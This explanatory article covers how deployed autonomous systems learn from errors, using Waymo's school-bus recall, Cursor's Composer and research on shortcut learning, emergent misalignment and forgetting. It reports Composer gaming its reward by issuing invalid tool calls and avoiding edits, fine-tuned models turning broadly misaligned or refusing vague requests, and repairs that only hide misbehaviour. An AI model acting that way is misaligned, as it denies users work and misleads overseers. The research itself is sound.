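# Learning from errors in deployed autonomous systems

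## What does it mean for a deployed system to learn from its errors?

A deployed system is one in real use rather than in development or testing. Examples include robotaxis, warehouse robots, programs that read medical scans and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by operating software). Most rely on machine learning, which means developers let a program derive its behaviour from examples instead of writing out every rule. Errors found during use can serve as new examples, so developers and customers often expect these systems to improve the longer they run. But the same process can also spread an error to every machine in a fleet, and a correction can introduce a new error or make an old one harder to see.

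Many current systems contain a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output on an example from the training data with the desired output and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the difference. It repeats this over the whole data set, usually many times. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an introduction for general readers, learning in the strict sense is this updating of weights.

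A network generalises when it gives the right output for cases outside its training data, which it does most reliably when they resemble the cases it was trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use, as when a car trained on dry city streets drives in snow, or a fraud detector trained on last year's purchases screens this year's. Because the world changes, a system can get worse after release even if nobody alters it. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a web page from a company that sells data software, cites a study in which 91% of 128 pairs of model and data set degraded over time.

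### One error, from the street to the software update

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had trouble with school buses in the autumn of 2025, and the public record is detailed enough to follow the error through most of the process. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo explained the error in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The software already included features to keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, it sometimes classed the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and made it drive on.

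When a vehicle drives on instead of waiting, the log records what happened next but not what would have happened if it had waited, so the system's choices partly determine its later training data. Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour, so there was no crash to show that the decision was wrong.

The event then has to reach a record that someone examines, so a system cannot learn from an event that neither a monitor nor a bystander notices. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a program called the Critic searches this driving for undesirable behaviour, and feedback from riders and communities adds to what it finds. Field monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, though Waymo only later established that it was the first of a series. Other signs came from outside the company.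 The cars received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The document opening that investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives "Media Reports" as the prompt.

Someone or something must also judge what went wrong. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that drives (the Driver), software that evaluates the driving (the Critic) and software that tests it (the Simulator), all derived from one underlying model. A blind spot in that model could in principle appear in all three. Waymo warns that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A critic built from a separate model would be a better safeguard against shared blind spots, although this concern is based on the design, not a known failure.

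People also misjudge situations. On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes the incident. If developers used an answer like that as a training label, it would push the software away from the correct behaviour.

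To select cases for training, developers must decide which events are the same error. By mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo vehicles, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault in its recall. The two numbers cover different periods and measure different things. The district treats every car that passes a stopped bus as having made the same mistake. But an engineer would separate a wrong prediction about who is blocking whom from a wrong answer given by a human adviser, and training on examples of one fault will not fix the other.

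A deployed system's learning depends as much on the cases discarded from its training as on those kept. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, at first threw out training examples in which its model, Composer, had issued an invalid tool call (a faulty request to read a file or run a command). *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

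In the cycle that Waymo describes, developers then update the Driver by generating a better alternative to the flagged behaviour and training it on that alternative. Because the alternative is constructed, nobody observed how the bus driver or the children would have responded to it. The same weights are also used in many situations, so adjusting them for one can change behaviour in another. The recall report for the school-bus fault mentions only "software changes", which may or may not have involved retraining.

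Waymo then tests the new version in simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, and the Critic checks the result. A safety review follows. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria the company applies before deploying safety-relevant updates. Tests can only catch faults that appear in their scenarios and that their scoring penalises, and the August release reached the public with the fault in it.

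Releasing a fix also takes time. Waymo decided on 30 October to release one ahead of its normal schedule and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, during the rollout. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update.

Whether the fix worked is in dispute. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company had seen "material improvement" since the update and was reviewing data on bus light patterns that it had gathered with the district. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counted two failed fixes and estimated that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times that of human drivers. This is, as he says, a back-of-the-envelope figure. His stronger point is that outsiders have little means of checking a company's statement that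 it has fixed something.

### Four ways to learn after release

Waymo writes that its Driver is "constantly learning", but according to its documents the learning happens in its data centres, and an improved Driver goes out only after the safety review. A car cited for passing a bus on Monday has the same software on Tuesday unless Waymo has installed a new release in between. An Austin school official complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. The comparison assumes, as many people do, that a robotaxi revises its own driving on the road as a person would.

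In online learning, which is how people commonly imagine deployed systems learn, the system's weights change while it operates, without a separate release. An error can change the system's behavior within moments. The change stays on one machine if each machine has its own weights, but reaches every user at once if they all share a single running model. Nobody approves each change, so the only safeguards are limits that developers built in beforehand and an operator who notices a problem and switches the learning off.

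With offline retraining, developers train a new version separately from the deployed system, possibly on data from the field, and then release it. An error in the new version can spread no faster than the release does. Waymo's August software took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, while Cursor can replace Composer every five hours. The developer can stop a bad version before release if tests reveal the problem, and can withdraw it afterwards.

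Fleet learning uses the experience of some machines to update all machines that run the same software. At Waymo, it works through offline retraining. One driver's bad habit affects one car, but a defect in shared software can affect the whole fleet. Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles and listed all of them as having the defect. The correction reached the cars through the same update channel as the defect, in under two weeks, because Waymo owns all the cars and needed no one's consent to update them. Whoever runs the update channel controls what the machines receive, and can limit the damage from a faulty version by sending it to a few machines first.

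Some systems learn by storing notes, without changing their weights. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up text saved in a separate database. A wrong note can do harm the next time the software retrieves it. The harm usually stays with one user or one agent, but it spreads further if several agents share the database. Anyone with access to the database can delete the note, but removing a lesson from a network's weights is much harder because no single weight contains it.

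### Continual learning in products today

Researchers use the term continual learning for a model that keeps learning from new data over time while retaining what it learned before. Retention is difficult because training a network on new material changes its weights and can erase earlier abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers of large language models therefore train and adjust a model, then fix its weights before releasing it. If a user praises an answer, the weights don't change. Transformer describes this as a protection for now, because malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users could erode its original training.

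As of late November 2026, no major developer appears to have released a general-purpose language model whose weights keep changing in use. In October, a columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint wrote that AI labs had yet to release such models and guessed that safety concerns were the reason. November's flagship models fit that description. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the new releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as separate versions, each with its own identifier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. A version number does not prove that the weights stay fixed, but a cutoff five months before release would be strange for a model that learned from daily use.

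Cursor's Composer comes closest among products. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, and uses these to calculate new weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if the results are good. In a comparison on live users, Jackson and colleagues found that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the customer's code and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the figures are the company's own. This is still offline retraining, though fast, because Cursor replaces the copy a customer is using rather than changing it. Each new version must still pass the tests, but a five-hour cycle leaves little room for human review.

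Start-ups are selling related services. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Trajectory lets companies connect an openly available model to their products and retrain it automatically on feedback from use. Its founders say that people keep control of the training. Noeri, another start-up, plans systems that correct their own instructions and retrain individual models where necessary, with staff approving the changes. According to Inc. Russia, Noeri has not yet presented independent comparative tests.

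Laboratory work has gone further. Google's Titans design places a frozen main model beside a small memory module that updates its own weights during use when the input is surprising. Hope, a later Google prototype built on Titans, lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. It outperformed a standard design on language tests, but Gabe Goodhart, an IBM software architect quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, said the results do not resolve forgetting. He also said fixed weights make commercial sense because customers trust a model that behaves consistently, while one that keeps learning could behave differently for each customer.

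In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other US universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the work had not been peer reviewed, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The experiment shows that a model can edit itself under close supervision, but it gives little evidence about months of unsupervised use.

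### Faults present at release and faults that come later

Any complex product has faults when it ships. Waymo's release of 7 November 2024 removed a software fault that had caused its vehicles to collide with chains and gates, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers every earlier version of the fifth-generation software. The school-bus behaviour, by contrast, appeared only with the August 2025 release, although the features behind it were older. The recall report on that behaviour does not connect the August change to lessons from the field. This case shows that an update can create an error, but not whether learning from earlier errors contributed.

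The date of an incident can be misleading about when the underlying fault arose. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, seven of them on a single day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which describes the resulting recall, covers only systems capable of driverless freeway operation. There are 3,871 of them, with production dates as early as March 2022. This looks like a case of distribution shift, in which a new setting exposed an old weakness. Someone who saw only the incident dates might have blamed a recent update.

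Tests before the first release can catch an original fault if they include the right situation, such as a construction zone, which is an obvious choice, but they cannot catch a fault introduced by a later update. A perfect school-bus test in July 2025 would have passed the software then in use, so only repeating the test on the August version could have caught the problem. With online learning, there would be no distinct version to retest. The columnist in Mint argues that if a language model's weights change continuously, an evaluation before release shows only what the model could do on the day of the test.

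More use affects the two kinds of fault differently, with some overlap. An original fault produces more incidents as the cars cover more miles, but its rate per encounter stays about the same, and each incident is another chance to find and remove it. A fault introduced by a single bad update behaves the same way from then on. But a fault inside a learning cycle can grow with use. Cursor based part of Composer's reward on the edits it made, so Composer could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Over successive rounds of training, Composer asked more clarifying questions and put off risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply and further training would not have reversed the trend. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

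## Why does a system learn the wrong lesson from an error?

A fault inside a learning cycle, such as Composer's growing reluctance to edit code, often starts with ambiguity. A few recorded failures fit many different rules about what went wrong, and training settles on one of them, which may not be the one the developers intended.

### Forty near-collisions at dusk

Imagine that a company's delivery robots record 40 near-collisions with pedestrians on city pavements over one winter, all at dusk and all beside parked vans. The developers retrain the software on these cases so that the robots slow down in similar situations. At least four rules would have slowed the robots in all 40 cases, but these rules lead to different behaviour in other situations.

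| Rule | The 40 cases | Noon, beside a van | Dusk, open pavement | Noon, beside a tall hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down in dim light | Slows | Full speed | Slows | Full speed |
| Slow down beside vans | Slows | Slows | Full speed | Full speed |
| Slow down beside vans in dim light | Slows | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed |
| Slow down where something blocks the view | Slows | Slows | Full speed | Slows |

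Suppose the real cause is that vans hide people who are about to step out. A robot that slows only in dim light will pass a van at full speed at noon, even though the van hides people just as well then as at dusk. A robot that slows only for vans will handle the van correctly but won't slow for the hedge, which can also hide people. If the real cause is instead that the camera works poorly in low light, then slowing in dim light is the right rule. The 40 records fit both explanations, and 400 more like them would not show which is correct.

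Cases from the last three columns would distinguish the rules, because no two rows have the same entries in all three. A few trips wouldn't be enough, since most passes end well even where the danger is real. If one pass in 500 beside a van leads to a near-collision, 100 passes at noon would produce none about 82% of the time, and the developers might conclude that noon is safe. They would need about 1,500 passes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one near-collision.

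### Rules that pass the usual test

Developers normally check a retrained system on examples kept out of its training. If the delivery company trained on 30 of its cases and held back 10, this test would catch software that had memorised 30 street corners. But all four rules in the table would pass the test, because the 10 held-back cases also happened at dusk beside vans.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails when conditions change. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position,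 and it used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes.

Practical systems also learn the wrong lesson. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

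Sometimes a shortcut scores as well as the right rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same average error on held-out data. The process accepts any predictor whose expected error on data like the training data is close to the minimum, so incidental choices, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, determine which one the developers get.

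D'Amour and colleagues varied such choices in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Versions that matched on the ordinary test behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. One kind of stress test changes a single feature of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Developers could test the delivery robot this way by showing its software the same stretch of pavement at noon and at dusk. The results also imply that two releases with identical scores may behave differently at noon, even if the developers trained both on the same 40 cases.

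Sometimes a shortcut improves the score. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and a program that reads photographs of those lesions gets better results if it uses the ink, so choosing the version with the best score favours the wrong rule. In underspecification, a good rule and a shortcut score equally well. Developers can then use the good rule without lowering the score, but they need other information to identify it, and more data from the same source can't supply it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a proof that two different causal models can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable.

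### How more information can make driving worse

Driving software can learn by imitation, meaning that developers record a skilled human and train a network to predict what the human did at each moment. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use a brake light to explain how this can go wrong:

1. A human driver sees a pedestrian and presses the brake.
2. A light on the dashboard comes on immediately.
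3. The camera records the dashboard along with the road, so the light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking.
4. Training rewards whatever predicts braking. Pedestrians look different every time, while the light always looks the same, so the network learns to brake when the light is on.
5. On further recordings of the human, the network scores well, because the human's foot still controls the light. It errs only at the instant when braking begins, and those few frames barely affect the average.
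6. On the road, the network controls the brake. A pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, and the car doesn't stop. Because the car doesn't brake, the light stays off.

If the developers cover the dashboard in the recordings, the same network has to use the view of the road and drives well. With the dashboard visible, the network treated an effect of braking as a cause of braking, an error that De Haan and colleagues call causal misidentification and others call causal confusion.

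The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also cite a test in which Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a driving program in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One version received the car's recent path as well as the current view. It predicted held-out driving better than the other version, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove worse, covering about half the distance (144.92 against 268.95), with 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision figures have wide margins of error, and Wang and colleagues did not test why the extra information hurt. De Haan and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which they printed the player's previous move on the screen of simple video games. In Pong, the network that could see the move had a lower prediction error but also a lower game score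 than the network that could not.

Their remedy was to train a network that could act on many guesses about which inputs were real causes, let it try them out, and keep the guess that earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this found the right causes within tens of attempts. They had not tried it on realistic driving, where a wrong guess could cause a crash. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead varies the system's starting state, which avoids having to consult the expert again. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators were looking, and still describes causal confusion as a common problem.

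A system is especially likely to learn the wrong lesson from records of errors, because they often contain traces of the correction. For example, if a remote operator had stopped a delivery robot in each of 40 recorded errors and its hazard lights had come on, the retrained software could learn to stop when its hazard lights were flashing.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Developers who discover a shortcut can try to train the system not to use it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested what happens when the data contain two shortcuts. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that a program must sort by whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each picture also has an urban or country background and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched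 the car 95% of the time. Both matched in 90.25% of pictures, only one matched in 9.5%, and neither matched in 0.25%. According to the paper's supplement, there were 4,000 training pictures of each type of car, so neither matched in only about 20 of the 8,000.

The table shows accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training set, and how many percentage points accuracy on unusual pictures differed from that figure. The rebalancing method resamples the training pictures so that the chosen cue no longer predicts the type of car.

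| Training method | Accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Rebalanced for object only | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Rebalanced for background only | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Rebalanced for both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Removing the object shortcut made the background problem about four times as large. Three other methods that corrected for only one cue also widened the gap for the other, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. Rebalancing for both cues worked, but overall accuracy fell sharply. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, avoided the trade-off. It trains a separate final layer for each known shortcut, on pictures in which that shortcut has been altered, and combines the layers according to which alteration a new picture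 resembles. Developers can use it only if they know the types of shortcut in advance.

Li and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and networks had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark to every test picture reduced the tested models' accuracy by an average of 10.7 points. When they trained a network to rely less on texture, the watermark's effect on the carton class grew from 30 points to 36.

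Li and colleagues describe these results as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi shows that a gap can widen even if the network gives that shortcut no extra weight. In his simplified model, each cue adds its weight to a score if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one, and the answer is right if the total is above zero. If the car has a weight of 2, the background 2.5 and the object 1, and only the background misleads, the score is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5. The answer is right, but only because the object happens to offset part of the background's weight. If developers then train the model to ignore the object, the score falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong.

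Alavi also proves that, in this model, accuracy on the worst combination of cues never falls as developers remove more shortcuts. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that every method that corrected for one cue raised accuracy on pictures in which both cues were unusual. But the worst case may be rare. Pictures with only an unusual background were 19 times as common in training as pictures with both cues unusual, so correcting for the object alone slightly raised accuracy on the rarer pictures and greatly lowered it on the more common ones. Developers can miss such damage if they test only for the shortcut they removed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, similarly criticizes tests of this kind for not establishing whether a model now uses meaningful features.

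### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

In language models, the wrong lesson can affect behaviour in general. Developers often adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small, specialised data set. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *An Emergent Mirage* that the matched control models in the 2025 study did not show the effect.

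Later experiments have also found high rates of misaligned answers with other kinds of training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on a narrow set of medical, financial or sports advice. The test used 168 questions outside those fields, with eight answers to each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

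A data set of reckless financial advice fits both the rule "give reckless financial advice" and the broader rule "give reckless advice". This explains how a model could learn the broader rule, but researchers disagree about why training would favour it. Some of the work that Rao and colleagues review attributes it to fine-tuning that strengthens "personas", patterns of internal activity associated with a toxic character. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning draws on tendencies the model already has.

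The controls are also in dispute. In one, the model learns from the same kind of insecure code, but the user asks for the code for teaching purposes. If that model stays well behaved, the apparent intent behind the code must matter more than the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which this control became more misaligned than the original model, and the paper's own measurements did not clearly rank the two conditions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, and that measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. It therefore compares each harmful data set with a matched benign one and also reports ability and coherence.

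Researchers also disagree on how widespread the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Yet Rao and colleagues reproduced it in a model with 14 billion. They chose risky financial advice because earlier work had found it produced the strongest effect, so the choice of data may explain part of the difference. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

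Attempts to repair a misaligned model can be misleading too. Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The good advice seemed to realign the model after only 40 examples, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Other repairs may hide the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three mitigations used in production. The mitigations lowered the rate of misalignment, but it reappeared after particular prompts, some entirely benign.

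Most of these experiments used data that researchers deliberately made harmful, so they don't show how often ordinary corrections from the field would have the same effect. They still give developers a reason to test a fine-tuned model outside the area they trained it in.

### Would more varied data solve the problem?

One explanation is that all these systems saw too narrow a range of cases. This is correct for the delivery robot, since enough trips past vans at noon, along open pavements at dusk and past hedges would eliminate three of the four rules. The company could collect some of these cases safely by rolling a dummy out from behind a van in a closed yard.

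Which cases developers add matters more than how many they add. Variety helps when it breaks the link between a shortcut and the right answer, and developers may not need to break every link. In Alavi's model, the true cause only has to outweigh all the remaining shortcuts combined. With the weights used earlier, removing the background shortcut would be enough, because the car's weight of 2 exceeds the object's weight of 1. Removing only the object shortcut would not be enough, because the background's weight is 2.5.

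Simply adding more data has worked less well. Some models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images were much less sensitive to Li and colleagues' watermark than a standard network, but none was free of the problem. One of the large image collections itself contained watermarked cartons. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robots that learned from people's preferences between pairs of movements and still picked up the wrong causes after many comparisons.

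Developers can also add variety by editing existing examples, such as by replacing a picture's background. The edits must leave the right answer unchanged, and automatic checks sometimes miss edits that change it. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, Alavi found that a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero once the model had fitted that edit. Standard techniques that discourage a model from fitting every example exactly made it more tolerant of bad edits. His model is far simpler than a robot's software, but developers who create corrected versions of field errors face a similar risk.

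For rare events, the data may contain almost no examples of the necessary combinations. When Li and colleagues rebalanced UrbanCars for both cues, they had only about 20 pictures of the rarest combination, and accuracy fell to 71.1%. A robotaxi company can record many encounters with school buses, but it can't wait until it has a representative sample of collisions with children.

War makes the shortage worse. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down in Iraq on 22 March 2003, killing both crew members. Patriot was automated but did not learn from data, and the inquiry also blamed other factors, including that the jet's identification signal did not reach the battery. But the case shows how far combat can depart from what designers expect.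 The US Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the first 30 days saw only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, along with 41,000 aircraft sorties. A classifier that mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile would have raised about 41 false alarms.

A learning system trained on those 30 days would have had nine examples of the threat it was built to stop, all from one opponent in one country. More real examples would require more attacks, and a future enemy might use different missiles. Exercises and simulations can add cases, but only those their designers thought of. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports a warning by Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that battlefield data will always vary more than the samples used to build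 and check a system. Opponents can also feed a system false information.

The US Army responded to the shootdowns partly by having people make more of the firing decisions. According to Brookings, Patriot crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Crews can still choose automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and typically do. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's studies of the incidents, warned in 2017 that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails.

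## How can correcting one error cause another?

Even when a system learns the right lesson from an error, it may start to fail in cases it used to handle. Software engineers call this a regression. It can happen within a single neural network if training for a new case changes weights that older abilities depend on. It can also happen between components if developers change one while another still relies on its old behavior.

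### How new training overwrites old abilities

Suppose a delivery robot calculates how hard to brake from two inputs. The "object" input is 1 if something is in the way, and the "bag" input is 1 if the object looks like a blowing plastic bag. Each input has a weight, and the brake command is the sum of the weights whose inputs are 1. At first the object weight is 1 and the bag weight is 0. The robot therefore brakes fully for a pedestrian, as it should, but also for a bag.

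The developers retrain the robot on recordings of bags, where the right command is 0. Both inputs are 1 in every recording, so each training step lowers both weights by the same amount. Training stops when the weights add up to 0, with the object weight at 0.5 and the bag weight at −0.5. The robot now ignores bags, but when a pedestrian steps out, it brakes at half strength because only the object weight applies.

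Weights of 1 and −1 would have handled both cases. Training only on recordings of bags doesn't produce these weights, because those recordings don't penalise weak braking for people. If the developers mix recordings of pedestrians into the new data, the weights settle at 1 and −1. Researchers call this replay. It works only if the developers have kept the old data and include examples of whatever the new training would damage.

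In a 1989 paper on networks that learn in sequence, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called the problem "catastrophic interference". Researchers have long asked whether broad earlier training protects a network from it. Ken McRae and Amy Hetherington claimed that it does in their 1993 paper, *Catastrophic interference is eliminated in pretrained networks*. Today's language models start from far broader training than any network of that time, and they still forget, though researchers disagree about how much.

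*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open language models, with up to 80 billion weights, before and after further training on legal or medical material. After the legal training, the 80-billion-weight model scored 0.4% higher on general knowledge and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its multilingual robustness (how well its abilities hold up in other languages) fell by 16.4%. A law firm that checked only the first two scores would have missed this drop.

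Some of the largest losses were in behaviour rather than knowledge. After fine-tuning on example answers, models in Google's Gemma family complied 54.9% less with requests that left something unspecified, and increasingly refused them. Fine-tuning on people's preferences between pairs of answers caused an average loss of under 3%, compared with 12.66% for example answers. But it also made models in Meta's Llama family 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests, so safety can weaken even when the average loss is small.

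Thede and colleagues then tried several remedies. Training on general material instead of legal material gave mixed results. Averaging the new weights with the old ones reduced forgetting, as did training only a small add-on to the network, but with both methods the model learned less about law. The researchers concluded that such blanket restrictions preserve old abilities but limit new learning, and that a better remedy would have to protect specific abilities.

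Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) report milder forgetting in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They examined almost 30 combinations of model and training method, and counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it. In most combinations they found low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in culture and factual knowledge and large gains in mathematics. Larger models generally forgot less. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size, while an earlier study that Harmon and colleagues cite found that forgetting increased with size.

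Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each group tested. Harmon and colleagues mainly compared models that developers had already released, and developers have an incentive to correct the worst losses before release. They also used multiple-choice questions, which can't reveal whether a model has started refusing vague requests. Thede and colleagues trained their own models with one fixed recipe and measured behaviour as well as knowledge. A company that makes frequent corrections from field data, with little time to tune each one, may be closer to Thede and colleagues' setup. Neither group tested driving software.

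A model can sometimes appear to have lost knowledge that it still has. Harmon and colleagues describe a model specialised in programming that could respond to a question about a US president with an answer buried in computer code. Showing it a few worked examples first reduced the problem, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. Such an answer is as unhelpful to users as if the knowledge had been lost, but developers can fix the problem more easily.

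### When one component relies on another

In many automated vehicles, one component detects objects, another predicts what other road users will do, and a third plans the vehicle's movement. Developers can test and improve each component separately, but the others may have come to depend on its faults.

Suppose the delivery robot should stop 1 metre short of a person, but its distance software underestimates every distance by 20 cm. The engineers who tuned the braking noticed only that the robot stopped too early, so they set it to stop at a reading of 80 cm, when the true distance is 1 metre. Later, another team corrects the distance software. Its readings are now exact and its test scores improve, but the robot stops 80 cm from people.

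Replaying old data to the distance software would not help, because neither component has forgotten anything. The engineers have to test the two components together, or at least know that the braking threshold depends on the distance readings. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this difficulty as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

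The component that relies on the old behaviour can also belong to someone else. A hospital might alert a doctor whenever a program that reads scans gives a probability of disease above 80%. If a new version is more accurate overall but gives more cautious probabilities, some patients who would have triggered an alert no longer do. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out more generally that a model with better average performance can still disrupt later processing steps.

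### How an average can hide new failures

Developers often compare two versions by the share of test scenarios each one fails. Suppose version A fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios. Version B passes 50 of these but fails 30 that version A passed.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 9,870 | 30 | 9,900 |
| A fails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,920 | 80 | 10,000 |

Version B looks like an improvement because the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, but 30 scenarios that used to be safe are now unsafe. The totals alone don't show this, because version B would also fail 80 scenarios if it had fixed 20 of the 100 original failures and broken nothing, or fixed all 100 and broken 80 other scenarios.

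Researchers call the 30 cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), by Yan and colleagues, defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. Here it is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. This rate looks tiny partly because it can never exceed the new version's failure rate, which is 0.8%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new version's failure rate. The result, 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%, is the share of version B's failures that the company could have avoided by keeping version A.

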